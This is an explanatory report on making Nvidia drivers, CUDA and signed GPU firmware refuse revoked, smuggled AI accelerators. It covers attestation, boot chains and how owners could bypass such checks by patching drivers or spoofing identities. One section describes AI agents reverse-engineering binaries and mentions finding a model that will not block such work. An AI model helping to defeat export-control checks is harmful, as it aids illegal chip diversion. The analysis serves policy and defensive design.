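# Using GPU Drivers, Firmware and Vendor Software to Refuse Revoked AI Accelerators

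## What it would mean for software to refuse a revoked chip

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the heavy arithmetic of training and running AI models. The best known are the data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs) of the American company Nvidia, such as the H100. Recent ones carry a cryptographic identity that Nvidia can revoke, or declare no longer valid. Revocation alone does not stop a chip from working. To stop it, software has to refuse the chip by declining to run, update or support it. Nvidia writes most of the software between an AI program and an Nvidia GPU, including the code that runs inside the GPU, so its software is a natural place to look for such a refusal.

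People want software to refuse revoked chips because of smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought computing power equal to about 660,000 H100s (90% interval: 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China, in breach of US export controls. That would be roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China. In a recent case, announced in the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), prosecutors accuse a company owner of shipping servers to China through third countries with false paperwork. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that export controls themselves include no means of checking who uses a chip after its sale.

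### Identity, signatures and revocation

A digital signature depends on two linked numbers, a private key that the signer keeps secret and a public key that the signer publishes. The signer uses the private key to compute a short string, the signature, from a file. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature matches the file. The check fails if even one letter of the file has changed, and in practice nobody without the private key can compute a signature that passes. A valid signature therefore shows who issued a file and that nobody has altered it since. It does not show whether the issuer still approves of the file, and it does not force anyone to run the check.

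A chip's identity consists of a private key inside the chip and a certificate from the maker. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2026) reconstructs how this works on the H100. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique key into fuses on the silicon, where nobody can change it and only a security processor in the chip can reach it. The certificate is a small signed file stating that the key's holder is a genuine Nvidia GPU. A chain of five certificates connects the chip to Nvidia's root key. The chip also combines its fused secret with fingerprints of the firmware it has loaded to derive another key, which it uses to sign reports. These reports, called attestations, show which chip produced them and what firmware it runs.

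Revoking a chip's identity does not change the chip. Nvidia runs an online status service for its certificates, using the standard protocol OCSP. According to Nvidia's *API Documentation*, anyone can submit a certificate's number and get back one of three results: good, revoked or unknown. The reply is signed and valid for a limited period, which is one day in the sample reply. To revoke a chip, Nvidia changes this reply and sends nothing to the chip itself. The chip's key stays in its fuses, its certificate still passes the signature check, and its arithmetic units work as before. A revoked chip is like a cancelled payment card, which fails only because shop terminals check with the bank.

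The chip's identity will not expire on its own either. Intel (2026), which offers a service that checks Nvidia GPUs for customers, publishes a sample result in which the certificates behind the GPU's report expire on 31 December 9999. The certificates on the accompanying reference files for the driver and firmware expire in 2027. An operating licence, meaning a signed permission that lapses unless someone renews it, would be separate from these certificates.

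### From an AI program down to the chip

Someone writing a short program to train a model probably uses Python and a framework such as PyTorch, and never addresses the GPU directly. The framework calls CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. CUDA's libraries contain ready-made GPU code for operations such as multiplying matrices, and its user-mode driver turns the program's requests into commands for the GPU. Nvidia does not publish that driver's source code.

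The kernel driver sits below CUDA. It runs inside the operating system with the privileges needed to set up the GPU, divide its memory and open the channels that carry commands. Nvidia publishes the source code of a Linux version, called the open kernel modules, and anyone may change and rebuild it.

The kernel driver hands much of its work to the GSP firmware, which is closed, signed Nvidia code that runs on a small processor inside the GPU. According to *GSP Firmware*, a chapter of Nvidia's Linux driver manual, the firmware performs start-up and management tasks that the driver used to perform on the computer's main processor. The firmware is used by default on every GPU from the Turing generation of 2018 onwards. Gu and colleagues decoded 1,588 types of command in the traffic between the driver and the firmware. The lowest layer is the root of trust, fixed code in the chip that checks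 the signature on the first firmware before allowing it to run. Each stage then checks the next.

The GSP firmware runs inside the chip but is stored on the owner's disk, as files that Nvidia ships in the driver package. The kernel driver passes these files to the GPU at start-up. The owner cannot edit them, because the signature check would then fail, but can choose which release to load, within whatever limits the chip sets on old versions. Gu, Stephen and colleagues note in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) that a signature check at start-up proves that firmware is authentic but cannot show whether its maker has since withdrawn it.

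### The owner's control of the machine

Whoever holds a diverted accelerator (one that has reached a user or country it was not licensed for) normally controls the computer it is installed in too. That person has administrator rights over the operating system, decides which driver to install and whether to update it, and can keep the machine offline. The central difficulty is making a refusal work even when this person tries to prevent it, and most arguments about particular designs concern this problem.

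Security engineers have designed against a similar adversary before, though for another purpose. In confidential computing, the GPU and a protected virtual machine encrypt the data that passes between them, so that a customer can rent a server without trusting the company that operates it. In the threat model that Gu and colleagues describe, the attacker may control the operating system, replace the GPU's firmware or pull the card out of the machine. The model excludes attacks that open the chip package. It also excludes attacks on availability, so confidential computing does not stop a hostile operator from switching the GPU off.

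The operator of a revoked chip wants the GPU on, while an outsider wants it off. The central problem is therefore how to stop a GPU against its operator's wishes, which confidential computing could set aside. In confidential computing, if Nvidia's verification service is unreachable, Intel's service, which relies on it by default, issues no pass, and a careful customer withholds its data. But someone using a smuggled GPU can disconnect it from the network and lose nothing, unless the GPU itself needs a fresh reply from outside to keep running.

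The driver, CUDA and the GSP firmware could each enforce a revocation. The driver and CUDA could check the chip's identity against a blocklist, a list of revoked chips, and refuse to start if it appears there. But they run on the owner's processor, so the owner can modify them to skip the check, and the kernel driver's published source code makes it much easier to modify. The GSP firmware could make the same check inside the chip. Its signature protects it from editing, so the obvious way to avoid the check is to load an older, validly signed release from before Nvidia added it.

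Nvidia's update servers could also refuse revoked chips by withholding new drivers and firmware from any chip that cannot prove a valid identity. Owners cannot change what the servers send by patching their own software. However, an owner whose chip already has working drivers and firmware can keep using it without updates, giving up later fixes and features.

A blocklist also permits every chip that is not on it, wherever the list is stored, so a machine that never receives the updated list will accept a newly revoked chip.

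### The check that exists today

Nvidia already provides a way to check whether a GPU's identity has been revoked, as part of confidential computing. A program called a verifier, running either in the customer's protected virtual machine or at a remote service, collects the chip's certificates, some from the GPU and some from the driver. According to Gu and colleagues, it then discards the root certificate that the driver supplied and uses its own copy, because a compromised driver could supply a false one. The verifier queries the status service about the certificates, checks the signature on the chip's report, and compares the firmware fingerprints in the report with reference values that Nvidia publishes. If everything passes, the user can choose to put the GPU into a "ready" state.

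That last step is the closest this arrangement comes to a refusal, because in confidential mode the GPU is not available for work until the user, or the user's management software, sets the state. According to Nvidia's guide to its attestation toolkit, the GPU does not become ready automatically after a check, and the guide does not describe the GPU itself testing whether the result was a pass. The guide also limits the step to machines with confidential computing switched on, and the person who controls the machine can leave that setting off.

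When the status service returns "revoked", the verifier records it. Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, a list of the fields in a verification result, includes a certificate status (valid, expired, invalid or revoked), a field for the reason, and a warning for certificates that Nvidia has only put on hold. For a revoked certificate in the GPU's chain, Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* recommends that the user stop using the device or software and obtain a replacement. This advice is sensible for a hospital or bank that wants to know whether it can trust a rented GPU with its records, but the buyer of a smuggled GPU has no reason to follow it.

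Attestation has begun to spread beyond confidential computing, but so far it still only provides information. The same toolkit can attest a GPU in ordinary mode. In 2026 Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence generally available. This monitoring service uses attestation to confirm the integrity of a customer's GPUs and sends alerts about problems. Customers install its software themselves, and Converge Digest describes the service as read-only, with no ability to change a GPU's configuration. For sites cut off from the internet, Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, which keeps a local copy of the revocation data. A local copy can go stale, and Nvidia's product terms (2026) require customers who serve others from such copies to publish how often they make them.

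Nvidia's public documents on attestation, certificate status and fleet monitoring describe no case in which a GPU, its driver or its firmware refuses ordinary computation because Nvidia has revoked the chip's identity. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, from August 2025, rules out the general idea, stating that Nvidia GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". When Nvidia announced its monitoring service that December, it repeated that its GPUs do not have them.

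Nvidia issued its August denial after Chinese authorities had raised questions about the security of its chips, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, so it had a commercial reason to be emphatic. Outsiders cannot read the closed firmware to confirm the denial, but the limited independent evidence is consistent with it. Gu and colleagues reconstructed the H100's start-up sequence and found signature checks on the firmware but no lookup of the chip's own revocation status, although they could not observe the part of the sequence that runs inside the GPU. Ansari, who reviewed 20 proposed mechanisms for governing AI hardware, likewise places enforcement built into the chip among the least mature.

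## Putting the check in CUDA or the driver

The easiest refusal to build is a short software check that runs when a program first opens the GPU. The driver or CUDA reads the chip's identity and looks for it on a blocklist. If the chip is listed, the software refuses to open a session, the connection through which a program sends work to the GPU. Nvidia could add this check to its next driver release without changing any hardware, so it would cover H100s already in use as well as new chips, provided their owners installed the release.

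In pseudocode, the design looks like this:

```
1  id   = read_signed_identity(gpu, fresh_random_number)
2  list = load_blocklist()
3  if not signature_is_valid(list, vendor_public_key): stop
4  if id is in list: stop
5  open_session(gpu)
```

The cryptography here is sound. The chip signs the fresh random number in line 1 with its private key, so nobody can replay an old answer, and line 3 detects a list from which someone has deleted an entry. However, all five lines run on the owner's processor, and the owner can change any of them. The owner could alter line 1 to return the identity of another chip in good standing, or delete lines 3 and 4. The owner could also defeat line 2 without editing it by supplying last year's list, which still has a valid signature but lacks this year's revocations. The GPU needs only line 5, and the commands that open a session are the same whether or not the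 earlier lines ran.

Nvidia could make the check stricter, for instance by having it stop when the list is missing or more than a month old. That would add a sixth line, which would run on the same processor and read the owner's clock. In practice, this design's security depends on how much work it takes to alter the file that contains the check. Altering the published kernel driver takes little work, while altering CUDA's closed user-mode driver takes more.

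### A signed driver and a regulator's token

porby (2023) proposes a more ambitious version in *One implementation of regulatory GPU restrictions*, a post on the online forum LessWrong. porby notes that Nvidia already uses driver licensing to push data-centre customers towards its more expensive products, so a regulator could build on an existing practice. For example, customers have to license Nvidia's vGPU software, which divides one GPU among several virtual machines, according to a reply in *vGPU for consumer hardware*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum.

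Under porby's scheme, GPUs would run only with properly signed drivers, and AI products would disable themselves unless they regularly received an authenticated token, a "green light", from a regulator. Owners would have to document each chip's chain of custody and allow audits. If the records were missing or the owner refused an audit, the regulator would stop sending tokens. Unlike under a blocklist, chips would be disabled by default, so a diverted chip would stop working once its registered owner failed to account for it, without anyone having to get an updated list onto a smuggler's machine.

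porby guessed that Nvidia might already require signed drivers. Nvidia does require signed firmware, but people run kernel drivers that they have changed and compiled themselves. The GPU cannot inspect the program on the computer's main processor. It receives commands and has no independent evidence of what produced them. Nvidia could give the driver a secret key with which to prove itself, but the key would then be on the owner's disk. Windows and Linux can both insist on signed drivers, but whoever owns the machine controls that setting. So the token would need a check inside the chip, in firmware, and once the firmware makes that check a signed driver adds little.

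One commenter objected that a chip that depends on regular permission would fail in large computing systems kept offline to protect sensitive or classified data. porby replied that the driver only needs a token, which someone can carry into an isolated network, and doesn't need to send anything out. Another commenter also disagreed with the objection, saying a server inside such a network could check signed licence files itself.

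porby's post also says plainly what it leaves out. It does not claim to stop an extremely capable hostile actor who holds both the hardware and the software. It is aimed at large companies in countries where such companies mostly obey the law, and its purpose is partly to make accidental violations impossible. That is a reasonable aim for a general regulation of AI computing, but a revocation scheme for smuggled chips starts with people who have already broken the law to get them.

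### What Nvidia publishes and what stays closed

Nvidia's Linux kernel driver consists of five kernel modules, which are pieces of code that Linux loads into its core. Until 2022 Nvidia supplied these modules only in proprietary form. According to *NVIDIA Transitions Fully Towards Open-Source GPU Kernel Modules* (Armstrong, 2024), the company released an open version with driver R515 in May 2022, under a choice of the MIT or GPL licence, both of which allow anyone to change and redistribute the code. That release targeted data-centre GPUs, and support for consumer and workstation cards was still in early testing. Nvidia's installers began selecting the open modules by default with driver R560 in 2024.

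The choice between the two versions depends on the generation of the GPU, as Armstrong and Nvidia's driver manual set out:

| Generation (example) | Proprietary modules | Open modules |
|---|---|---|
| Maxwell, Pascal, Volta (V100) | Required | Incompatible |
| Turing, Ampere (A100), Ada, Hopper (H100) | Available | Available, and recommended by Nvidia |
| Grace Hopper, Blackwell (B200) and later | Unsupported | Required |

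For the newest accelerators, then, Nvidia supports only a kernel driver that the owner may edit. An H100 owner can choose between that driver and the proprietary one, so a check in only the proprietary modules would achieve nothing on that chip. Nvidia also publishes the source code with every driver release, so anyone could read a new check in the kernel driver as soon as it shipped, and could compare that release with the previous one to see what had changed.

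Nvidia had practical reasons for the switch. An Nvidia employee explained in *Clarifying 560 series drivers' open sourced'ness vs kernel-module-type=proprietary* that it took a lot of resources to run every test on three configurations: the closed modules, the closed modules with GSP firmware, and the open modules. According to a commenter on LWN, a Linux news site, Nvidia could also publish the driver without revealing much about how the chip works, because the code that manages the GPU at a low level was already in the closed GSP firmware. The file sizes in the first open release fit this account. The compiled core of the proprietary module was 44 megabytes, including some other firmware, while the core of the open module was 6.3 megabytes. The GSP firmware file was 39 megabytes.

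The GSP firmware below the kernel driver is still closed source, as are the user-mode components above it, including CUDA's own driver. Nvidia says the user-mode components are the same whichever version of the kernel modules the owner chooses. The Nvidia employee on the forum knew of no plans to publish source code for any other part of the driver.

Someone could therefore remove a check from the open modules by deleting its code and recompiling the rest. This is routine work for a Linux programmer, and Nvidia's manual explains how to build the modules from source because customers have legitimate reasons to do it. The same method wouldn't work on CUDA or the GSP firmware, because their source code isn't public.

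Both the GSP firmware and CUDA's user-mode driver are closed, but the GPU's signature check covers only the firmware. The user-mode driver is an ordinary file on the owner's disk, so someone who works out which machine instructions perform the revocation check can alter them directly. Closed source code can also leak. *Hackers Threaten to Release NVIDIA GPU Drivers Code* reports that in 2022 the hacking group LAPSUS$ stole about a terabyte of data from Nvidia, including source code for its drivers and firmware.

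A check in CUDA is also vulnerable because CUDA reaches the chip through the kernel driver. If the check reads only a serial number, a rewritten kernel module could supply a different chip's number, and the closed check would pass unmodified. The signed answer in line 1 of the pseudocode prevents simple substitution, so a check in CUDA should require it. Even then, an owner who also had a chip in good standing could forward the challenge to that chip and return its answer. To prevent this, the firmware would have to make the session itself depend on the key of the chip that does the work.

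### Limits that Nvidia has already kept in its drivers

For years Nvidia has used its drivers to disable features that its cheaper cards could physically support. These limits protect prices and are unrelated to revocation, but they show how long a driver restriction lasts when some owners want it removed.

Direct transfer between GPUs is the closest parallel, because it involves AI work and the open kernel modules. When a model is too large for one GPU, several GPUs share it and exchange data constantly. Direct transfer lets them read and write one another's memory. Otherwise, the data must pass through the computer's main processor and memory. Nvidia blocks direct transfer on consumer cards, but *Patching NVIDIA's driver and vLLM to enable P2P on consumer GPUs* (2026) reports that the hardware handles it without trouble and that a community version of the open kernel modules restores it.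 In *P2P issue using two RTX 5090 GPUs*, a user on Nvidia's forum also mentions modified drivers for the previous generation of cards.

The gain from this modification can be slight. *Dual RTX 5090 TP=2* describes one owner's test of a language model on two RTX 5090 cards, using a modified module from the 610 driver series. Direct transfer was faster in eight of nine workloads, and 2.7% faster on average across all nine, with one timed run for each. In an earlier, longer test on the same machine, it was 5–7% slower. Hobbyists have thus kept a modified kernel driver working on recent releases for an unreliable gain of a few per cent. The owner of a revoked accelerator would have a stronger reason to modify the driver, because the chip would not work otherwise.

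Virtualisation limits failed even before Nvidia had published any kernel source. In 2021 developers enabled vGPU on consumer cards, which had always had the necessary hardware, according to KitGuru's *Modders unlock GPU virtualisation on GeForce and Quadro graphics cards*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Virtualization Unlocked On Gaming GPUs via Hack* says the method worked on Linux but not with Windows or VMware, and judges it useless to most users for that reason. A related restriction stopped a virtual machine from taking over a whole consumer card. Owners had long evaded it by the time Nvidia lifted it in a March 2021 driver, according to StorageReview.

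Nvidia also caps the number of video streams that a consumer card may encode at once. TechSpot's *Nvidia GeForce users can now encode more simultaneous streams* reported in 2023 that the company had raised the cap to five, and that a third-party patch removing the cap had existed since 2021 and kept up with new drivers. A reader commenting on Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Lifts Some Video Encoding Limitations from Consumer GPUs* points out that each driver update removes the patch, so the owner has to apply it again.

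The virtualisation and encoding cases both date from 2021, a year before the open modules appeared, so keeping the source code closed did not protect those limits. The cases are imperfect evidence, though, because Nvidia had little reason to fight hobbyists over video streams and relaxed two of the restrictions voluntarily. It put more effort into its mining limiter, which did not rely on the driver alone.

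### AMD's open driver

AMD, Nvidia's main rival in data-centre GPUs, would find a driver check even harder to defend. Its Linux driver, amdgpu, is part of the Linux kernel, so the source code is public and AMD is only one of the parties who distribute it. Much of ROCm, AMD's counterpart to CUDA, is open too. Owners of some cards can also do without amdgpu. tinygrad's *AM Driver* documents an independent driver that sends work to recent AMD consumer cards with amdgpu unloaded, and that can still reload the chip's firmware when it resets the GPU. The Linux kernel's *GPU Driver Documentation* lists an amdgpu interface for a "Peak Tops Limiter", which from its name restricts arithmetic speed. An owner can change whatever the open driver writes to such an interface, so it could reliably slow a revoked chip only if the limit were held in firmware. A refusal meant to resist the owner would have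 to run on the closed security processor in AMD's chips, which has a role similar to that of Nvidia's.

### Doing without CUDA

A check in CUDA would be separate from one in the kernel driver, and abandoning CUDA is much harder than rebuilding a driver module. AI frameworks depend on CUDA's libraries, which Nvidia has spent many years tuning to its chips. TechInsights (2026), an analyst firm, describes the result as "durable lock-in" and says that compilers and the careful use of memory now limit the real performance of AI chips. If CUDA refused a chip, the chip's owner could alter Nvidia's files to skip the check or try to run the chip with other software.

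Much of the software known as a CUDA alternative is no help with the second option, because it runs CUDA programs on other companies' chips. ZLUDA, the best known of these translation layers, targets AMD's consumer GPUs. ZLUDA's *FAQ* calls support for Nvidia GPUs unlikely, since their owners can use the original CUDA, and excludes AMD's server-class GPUs. According to Tom's Hardware's *CUDA emulator for AMD GPUs Zluda loses funding with v6 release*, ZLUDA has lost its funding and is again its developer's weekend project, though AMD, Spectral Compute and the Chinese GPU maker Moore Threads offer other ways to move CUDA programs to different hardware. These tools make it easier to replace a refused Nvidia chip with a rival's, but they don't bring the refused chip back into use.

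Bringing it back takes an independent runtime, software that sends work to an Nvidia GPU without Nvidia's user-mode driver. Several exist, and they differ a good deal in maturity:

- LibreCUDA talks directly to the open kernel modules and can load and start compiled CUDA programs. Its developers describe it as an early project with only rudimentary functions, not ready for production.
- tinygrad is a small AI framework from the start-up Tiny Corp. tinygrad's *Runtimes* lists a runtime of its own for Nvidia GPUs alongside the one that uses CUDA. The list names the Ampere and Ada generations but not Hopper, to which the H100 belongs.
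- NVK is an independent driver for Vulkan, an open standard for graphics and general computation. Mesa's *NVK* describes it as fully conformant, but warns that support for a new GPU generation may take up to a year. It can also load ready-made CUDA binaries, experimentally and only where a binary for that exact GPU exists, as Tom's Hardware's *Open source Nvidia Vulkan driver NVK gains experimental DLSS support* reports.

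A demonstration from April 2026 gives an idea of performance without CUDA. Apple had just approved a Tiny Corp driver that lets Macs use external Nvidia and AMD GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Apple rubberstamps an open source driver to allow Nvidia GPUs to run*. CUDA no longer supports Macs, so the driver works without it. Notebookcheck's *Nvidia RTX 5090 runs on macOS with new custom driver* describes a test in which an RTX 5090 ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, at about 7.5 tokens (word fragments) per second.

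That is very slow for such a card. To produce each token, the GPU must read all of the model's roughly 8 billion parameters, or about 16 gigabytes at the usual 16-bit precision. An RTX 5090 reads its memory at about 1.8 terabytes per second, so it can produce at most about 110 tokens per second, and the demonstration reached no more than 7% of that. Notebookcheck attributes the shortfall to inefficient automatically generated GPU code, not to the cable between the Mac and the card. There would be little reason to smuggle an accelerator that lost nine-tenths of its speed in this way.

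The figure describes one immature program on one consumer card, though, and software gets faster. Someone running thousands of identical accelerators on a few large models would need only a limited set of operations, and could spread the cost of writing fast code for them over the whole fleet. The employee on Nvidia's forum did confirm that CUDA's closed components cannot currently run on nouveau, the independent kernel driver, so an owner who switches to nouveau loses CUDA. But the owner of a revoked chip doesn't need to switch, since anyone can modify Nvidia's open modules, which work with the real CUDA. It is cheaper to keep Nvidia's fast libraries and disable the check, which requires reverse engineering.

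### Reverse engineering with AI agents

Reverse engineering means working out what a program does from its machine code alone. It used to take scarce specialists a long time, and that labour was the main protection for a check inside CUDA. In 2026, AI coding agents greatly reduced the labour required.

Decompilation, the rebuilding of readable source code from a finished program, shows the change most clearly. On 15 October the administrator of decomp.dev, a site where volunteers coordinated the decompilation of video games, announced its closure. According to *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026), the administrator said that a moderately sized game used to take several active contributors years. Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had sped up the work so much that the site could no longer track which projects people were leading, and the collaboration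 it existed for had broken down. In the same month, *500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) described three months spent directing AI agents, which used more than 500 billion tokens, to rebuild a popular first-person shooter from its compiled files. The goal was a stable and complete version of the game.

Test results support this. *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries* (Popular AI, 2026) reports OpenAI's scores on SRE-Bench, a set of reverse-engineering problems built from private programs that the models are unlikely to have seen in training. GPT-6 Astra fully solved 88.0% of the problems on the first attempt and 99.2% within four. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7%. OpenAI ran its cyber evaluations without the safeguards that apply to ordinary customers, and the best scores required a large computing budget. A well-funded smuggling operation could afford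 that much computing, but it would have to find a capable model that does not block the request.

TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* says these successes depend on having an automatic way to check the agent's work. Most of the game projects aim for source code that compiles into a byte-for-byte copy of the original file, so an agent can keep trying for hours without a person grading the result. Many also build on years of work by volunteers, and CUDA's closed driver may have no equivalent.

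A revocation check meets TechSpot's condition well, because the owner can see whether the revoked chip opens a session and then compare its calculations with those of a chip in good standing. The job is also much smaller than rebuilding a game, since the owner needs to understand only one decision and can leave the rest of the program alone. Writing fast GPU code for an independent runtime meets the condition too, because a matrix multiplication has a known right answer and a measurable speed. For the same reason, repeating a patch after every driver update becomes less of a nuisance. Popular AI reports that game players already use AI to repair modifications that an update has broken.

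Nvidia could respond by hiding the check better. It might scatter copies through CUDA's libraries, disguise them, or make them act hours into a job, so that a test at start-up would miss them. Popular AI notes that large, deliberately obscured programs remain much harder for AI, as do programs that depend on a server. But if a hidden check misfired during a lawful customer's training run, the customer and Nvidia's own support staff would find the fault very difficult to diagnose. The agents also improved a great deal between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, so a disguise that works today may not last for the working life of a chip.

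### Whom the check would still stop

A driver check is still useful because many owners will never modify a driver. If a broker sells used H100s to a small company without disclosing that Nvidia has revoked them, the company will see a revocation message after it installs the standard software and will probably ask for its money back. The prospect of refunds should lower what brokers will pay for diverted chips. The check only has to be in the software that most people install to have this effect.

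Firms that depend on Nvidia's support have a different reason to comply, since they would be asking Nvidia for help with a driver they had altered to evade a revocation. Banks, hospitals and cloud companies also have auditors and insurers, who would not welcome the use of an unofficial driver from an unknown programmer. This is close to what porby had in mind. Rebuilding a driver to get past a revocation notice is deliberate and leaves evidence, so a company that did it could not later claim to have overlooked the rules.

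The check deters large operations less, however, because removing it costs about the same for any number of chips. Suppose that the engineering costs $2 million and that a working accelerator is worth $25,000 more to its owner than a refused one. The work then pays for itself at 80 chips. A laboratory with eight would not attempt it, but for an operation with thousands the expense would be minor, and cheaper reverse engineering would lower the threshold further. Small buyers may not be deterred for long either. The modified drivers for consumer cards spread because one group did the work and many others copied it, and a smuggler could sell servers with the altered software already installed.

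## Putting the check in signed firmware

The GPU verifies a signature on its GSP firmware, so an owner cannot edit out a revocation check as they could in a driver. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) adds that hardware blocks any change to the loaded code until the next reset. Firmware is therefore the first layer below the AI program that the owner cannot rewrite.

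Nvidia has required signed firmware since the second Maxwell generation of 2014, according to *nouveau*, Airlie's talk on the independent Linux driver for Nvidia GPUs. The requirement therefore covers every accelerator that smugglers now trade. During the Turing and Ampere generations, Nvidia added encrypted firmware, a way to revoke old firmware, and countermeasures against electrical tampering.

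A check inside the GPU can also use the chip's fused identity key directly, so the owner cannot substitute a different chip's response. However, the GPU has no network connection of its own, so the blocklist would still have to come through the owner's computer.

### How an Ampere GPU starts

Besides its arithmetic units, an Nvidia GPU contains several small processors for management and security. On Ampere GPUs, most of these are Falcons. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)*, "heavy-secure" code on a Falcon can reach nearly everything on the chip, and the hardware checks its signature before the code runs. "Light-secure" code has fewer privileges, and heavy-secure code normally has to load it.

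The start-up sequence, which the Linux kernel documentation's *FWSEC (Firmware Security)* also covers in part, goes like this:

1. After a reset, the GPU runs FWSEC, a signed heavy-secure program from the VBIOS, the memory on the card that holds its start-up code. FWSEC verifies and loads the code for other small processors, including the one that manages power. This is over before the operating system loads a driver.
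2. The driver runs FWSEC again to set aside a protected region of GPU memory, which only heavy-secure code can then reach.
3. The driver loads the Booter, another heavy-secure program, onto a security processor called SEC2. SEC2's boot ROM, which is fixed in the silicon, checks the Booter's signature and starts it.
4. The Booter checks the signature on the GSP firmware and starts it on the GSP with light-secure privileges.

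The owner controls the driver, which does most of the fetching and copying. This doesn't weaken the scheme, because the driver doesn't decide what may run. The boot ROM rejects an altered Booter, and the Booter rejects altered GSP firmware. The first check has to be in ROM because an owner who could rewrite it could make it approve a false Booter, which could then approve anything else.

### How Hopper and Blackwell GPUs start

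Hopper GPUs such as the H100 have a separate processor for this job, the Foundation Security Processor (FSP). It replaces most of the Ampere stages, and the driver has much less to do. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* and Gu and colleagues describe the sequence between them:

1. The FSP starts from its own boot ROM as soon as the GPU has power, without waiting for the computer's processor. The boot ROM checks the FSP's firmware.
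2. The driver takes two files from its own package and puts them in the computer's ordinary memory. One is the GSP firmware and the other is a small loader called the FMC.
3. The driver sends the FSP a single message containing the FMC's address in memory, a hash (a short fingerprint of the file), a public key and a signature.
4. The FSP copies the FMC, checks its signature and starts it.
5. The FMC copies the GSP firmware into the GPU's memory, checks that too, and starts it on the GSP.

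In steps 4 and 5, the FSP copies the files before checking them because they start in memory that the owner controls. If the FSP checked a file there and then copied it, the owner could replace the file between the check and the copy.

Gu and colleagues cite an Nvidia engineer's account that some boards have a separate Microchip controller that also authenticates the FSP's firmware. Someone who replaced that controller would still have to get past the boot ROM inside the GPU. Gu and colleagues infer from the driver's source code that, on Blackwell, SEC2 can also start the GSP through a process much like the FSP's.

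### How the chip recognises Nvidia's key

It seems odd that the driver supplies the public key, given that the owner controls the driver. The signatures use RSA with a 3,072-bit key, which consists of a large number *n* and a smaller number *e*. The FSP takes the hash *h* of the FMC and tests whether the signature *s* satisfies

*s*^*e* mod *n* = *h* (with standard padding)

The FSP must also test whether the public key is Nvidia's. Otherwise, anyone could generate a new key pair, sign an altered FMC with the private key and put the public key in the message, and the equation would still hold.

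The kernel documentation does not describe that test. Manufacturers usually put a hash of the genuine public key in the chip's ROM or fuses. The chip then hashes whatever key it receives and stops if the two hashes differ. Storing a hash saves space because a 384-bit hash takes 48 bytes, while *n* alone takes 384. Nvidia's guarantee that only its own firmware runs depends on a stored value of this kind.

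AMD's server processors have a similar arrangement. According to *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (2021), code in the ROM of AMD's security processor loads a public key that validates the later stages of firmware. On Zen 3, a different key, embedded in the preceding stage, validates one of those later stages. A vendor can therefore replace the later keys with a firmware update, but it can't replace a key whose hash is in the chip's ROM.

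### Open drivers still load Nvidia's firmware

The open kernel modules let an owner change everything the kernel driver does, and independent programmers have written their own drivers. But none of the main drivers can run a modern GPU at full speed without Nvidia's firmware. If one could, a refusal in the firmware would be easy to avoid.

Nouveau, the older of the independent Linux drivers, now loads the GSP firmware. *A Nouveau graphics driver update* (Corbet, 2023) reports a talk by Airlie, who maintains the Linux graphics subsystem, in which he said that Nvidia lets Linux distributors ship the firmware. Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git* reports that Nouveau can run RTX 20 and 30 cards without the firmware but needs it from the RTX 40 series onwards.

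Nouveau's intended successor, Nova, depends on the firmware from the start. Rust for Linux's *Nova GPU Driver* explains that the GSP firmware now contains most of the hardware details that Nouveau's developers had to reverse-engineer. Nova starts the GSP and sends it requests through a queue. In a 2026 exchange on the Linux kernel mailing list, a developer told a tester that Nova worked with only one version of the firmware files and would not boot without it.

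A refusal in the GSP firmware would therefore still work if someone rebuilt the kernel driver or wrote a new one. It would reach users of independent drivers late, though, because the firmware's interface changes from release to release, and Nova's developers have to adapt their driver before it can load a newer version.

A check in the GSP firmware alone could miss older chips such as the A100 when they run without that firmware. Nvidia's employee on the developer forum listed the closed kernel modules without GSP firmware as a separate configuration. Nvidia could instead put the check in FWSEC, which runs after every reset regardless of the driver. But FWSEC is in the card's VBIOS, so the owner would have to install the new version, and few owners of smuggled cards would do that.

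### What a refusal could do

The bluntest way to refuse a revoked chip is to keep it from starting. The FSP or the FMC would check a signed blocklist and, if the chip was on it, stop before launching the GSP firmware. The driver would get an error message and no working GPU. Nvidia could build the list into the firmware. Eight bytes per chip is enough to make a mistaken match very unlikely. At that size, a list of 660,000 chips would take 5.3 megabytes, a modest addition to a GSP firmware file of about 39 megabytes.

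The H100 already has part of this behaviour, because it can temporarily shut out its host computer to protect a customer's data. *Hopper Confidential Computing* (Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, 2023) explains that when a confidential session ends, the GPU stays locked until its next reset. After the reset, the computer cannot reach the GPU's memory or registers until firmware has wiped the previous customer's data.

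A second possibility is that the GPU starts but accepts no work. The GSP manages the GPU's resources, so its firmware could refuse to set up the channels through which programs send calculations. The chip could still identify itself and report its temperature and the reason for the refusal, which would help an innocent buyer. However, the GSP does not handle each calculation, because it communicates only with the kernel driver and CUDA sends much of its work directly to other parts of the GPU. If a revocation arrived during a training run, the firmware would therefore have to close open channels or wait for the next reset.

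The firmware would also have to block any way of setting up the hardware without it. In ordinary mode, an administrator can read and write many of the GPU's control registers directly. Gu and colleagues tried to read the whole 16-megabyte register space of an H100 in both ordinary and confidential modes. In ordinary mode, 7.94% of the reads returned a value. In confidential mode, only 0.02% did (1,042 fields), because a hardware firewall hid almost everything else. Nobody outside Nvidia knows whether the registers exposed in ordinary mode are enough to start a calculation without the GSP. A careful design would turn on a similar firewall whenever the firmware refused a chip.

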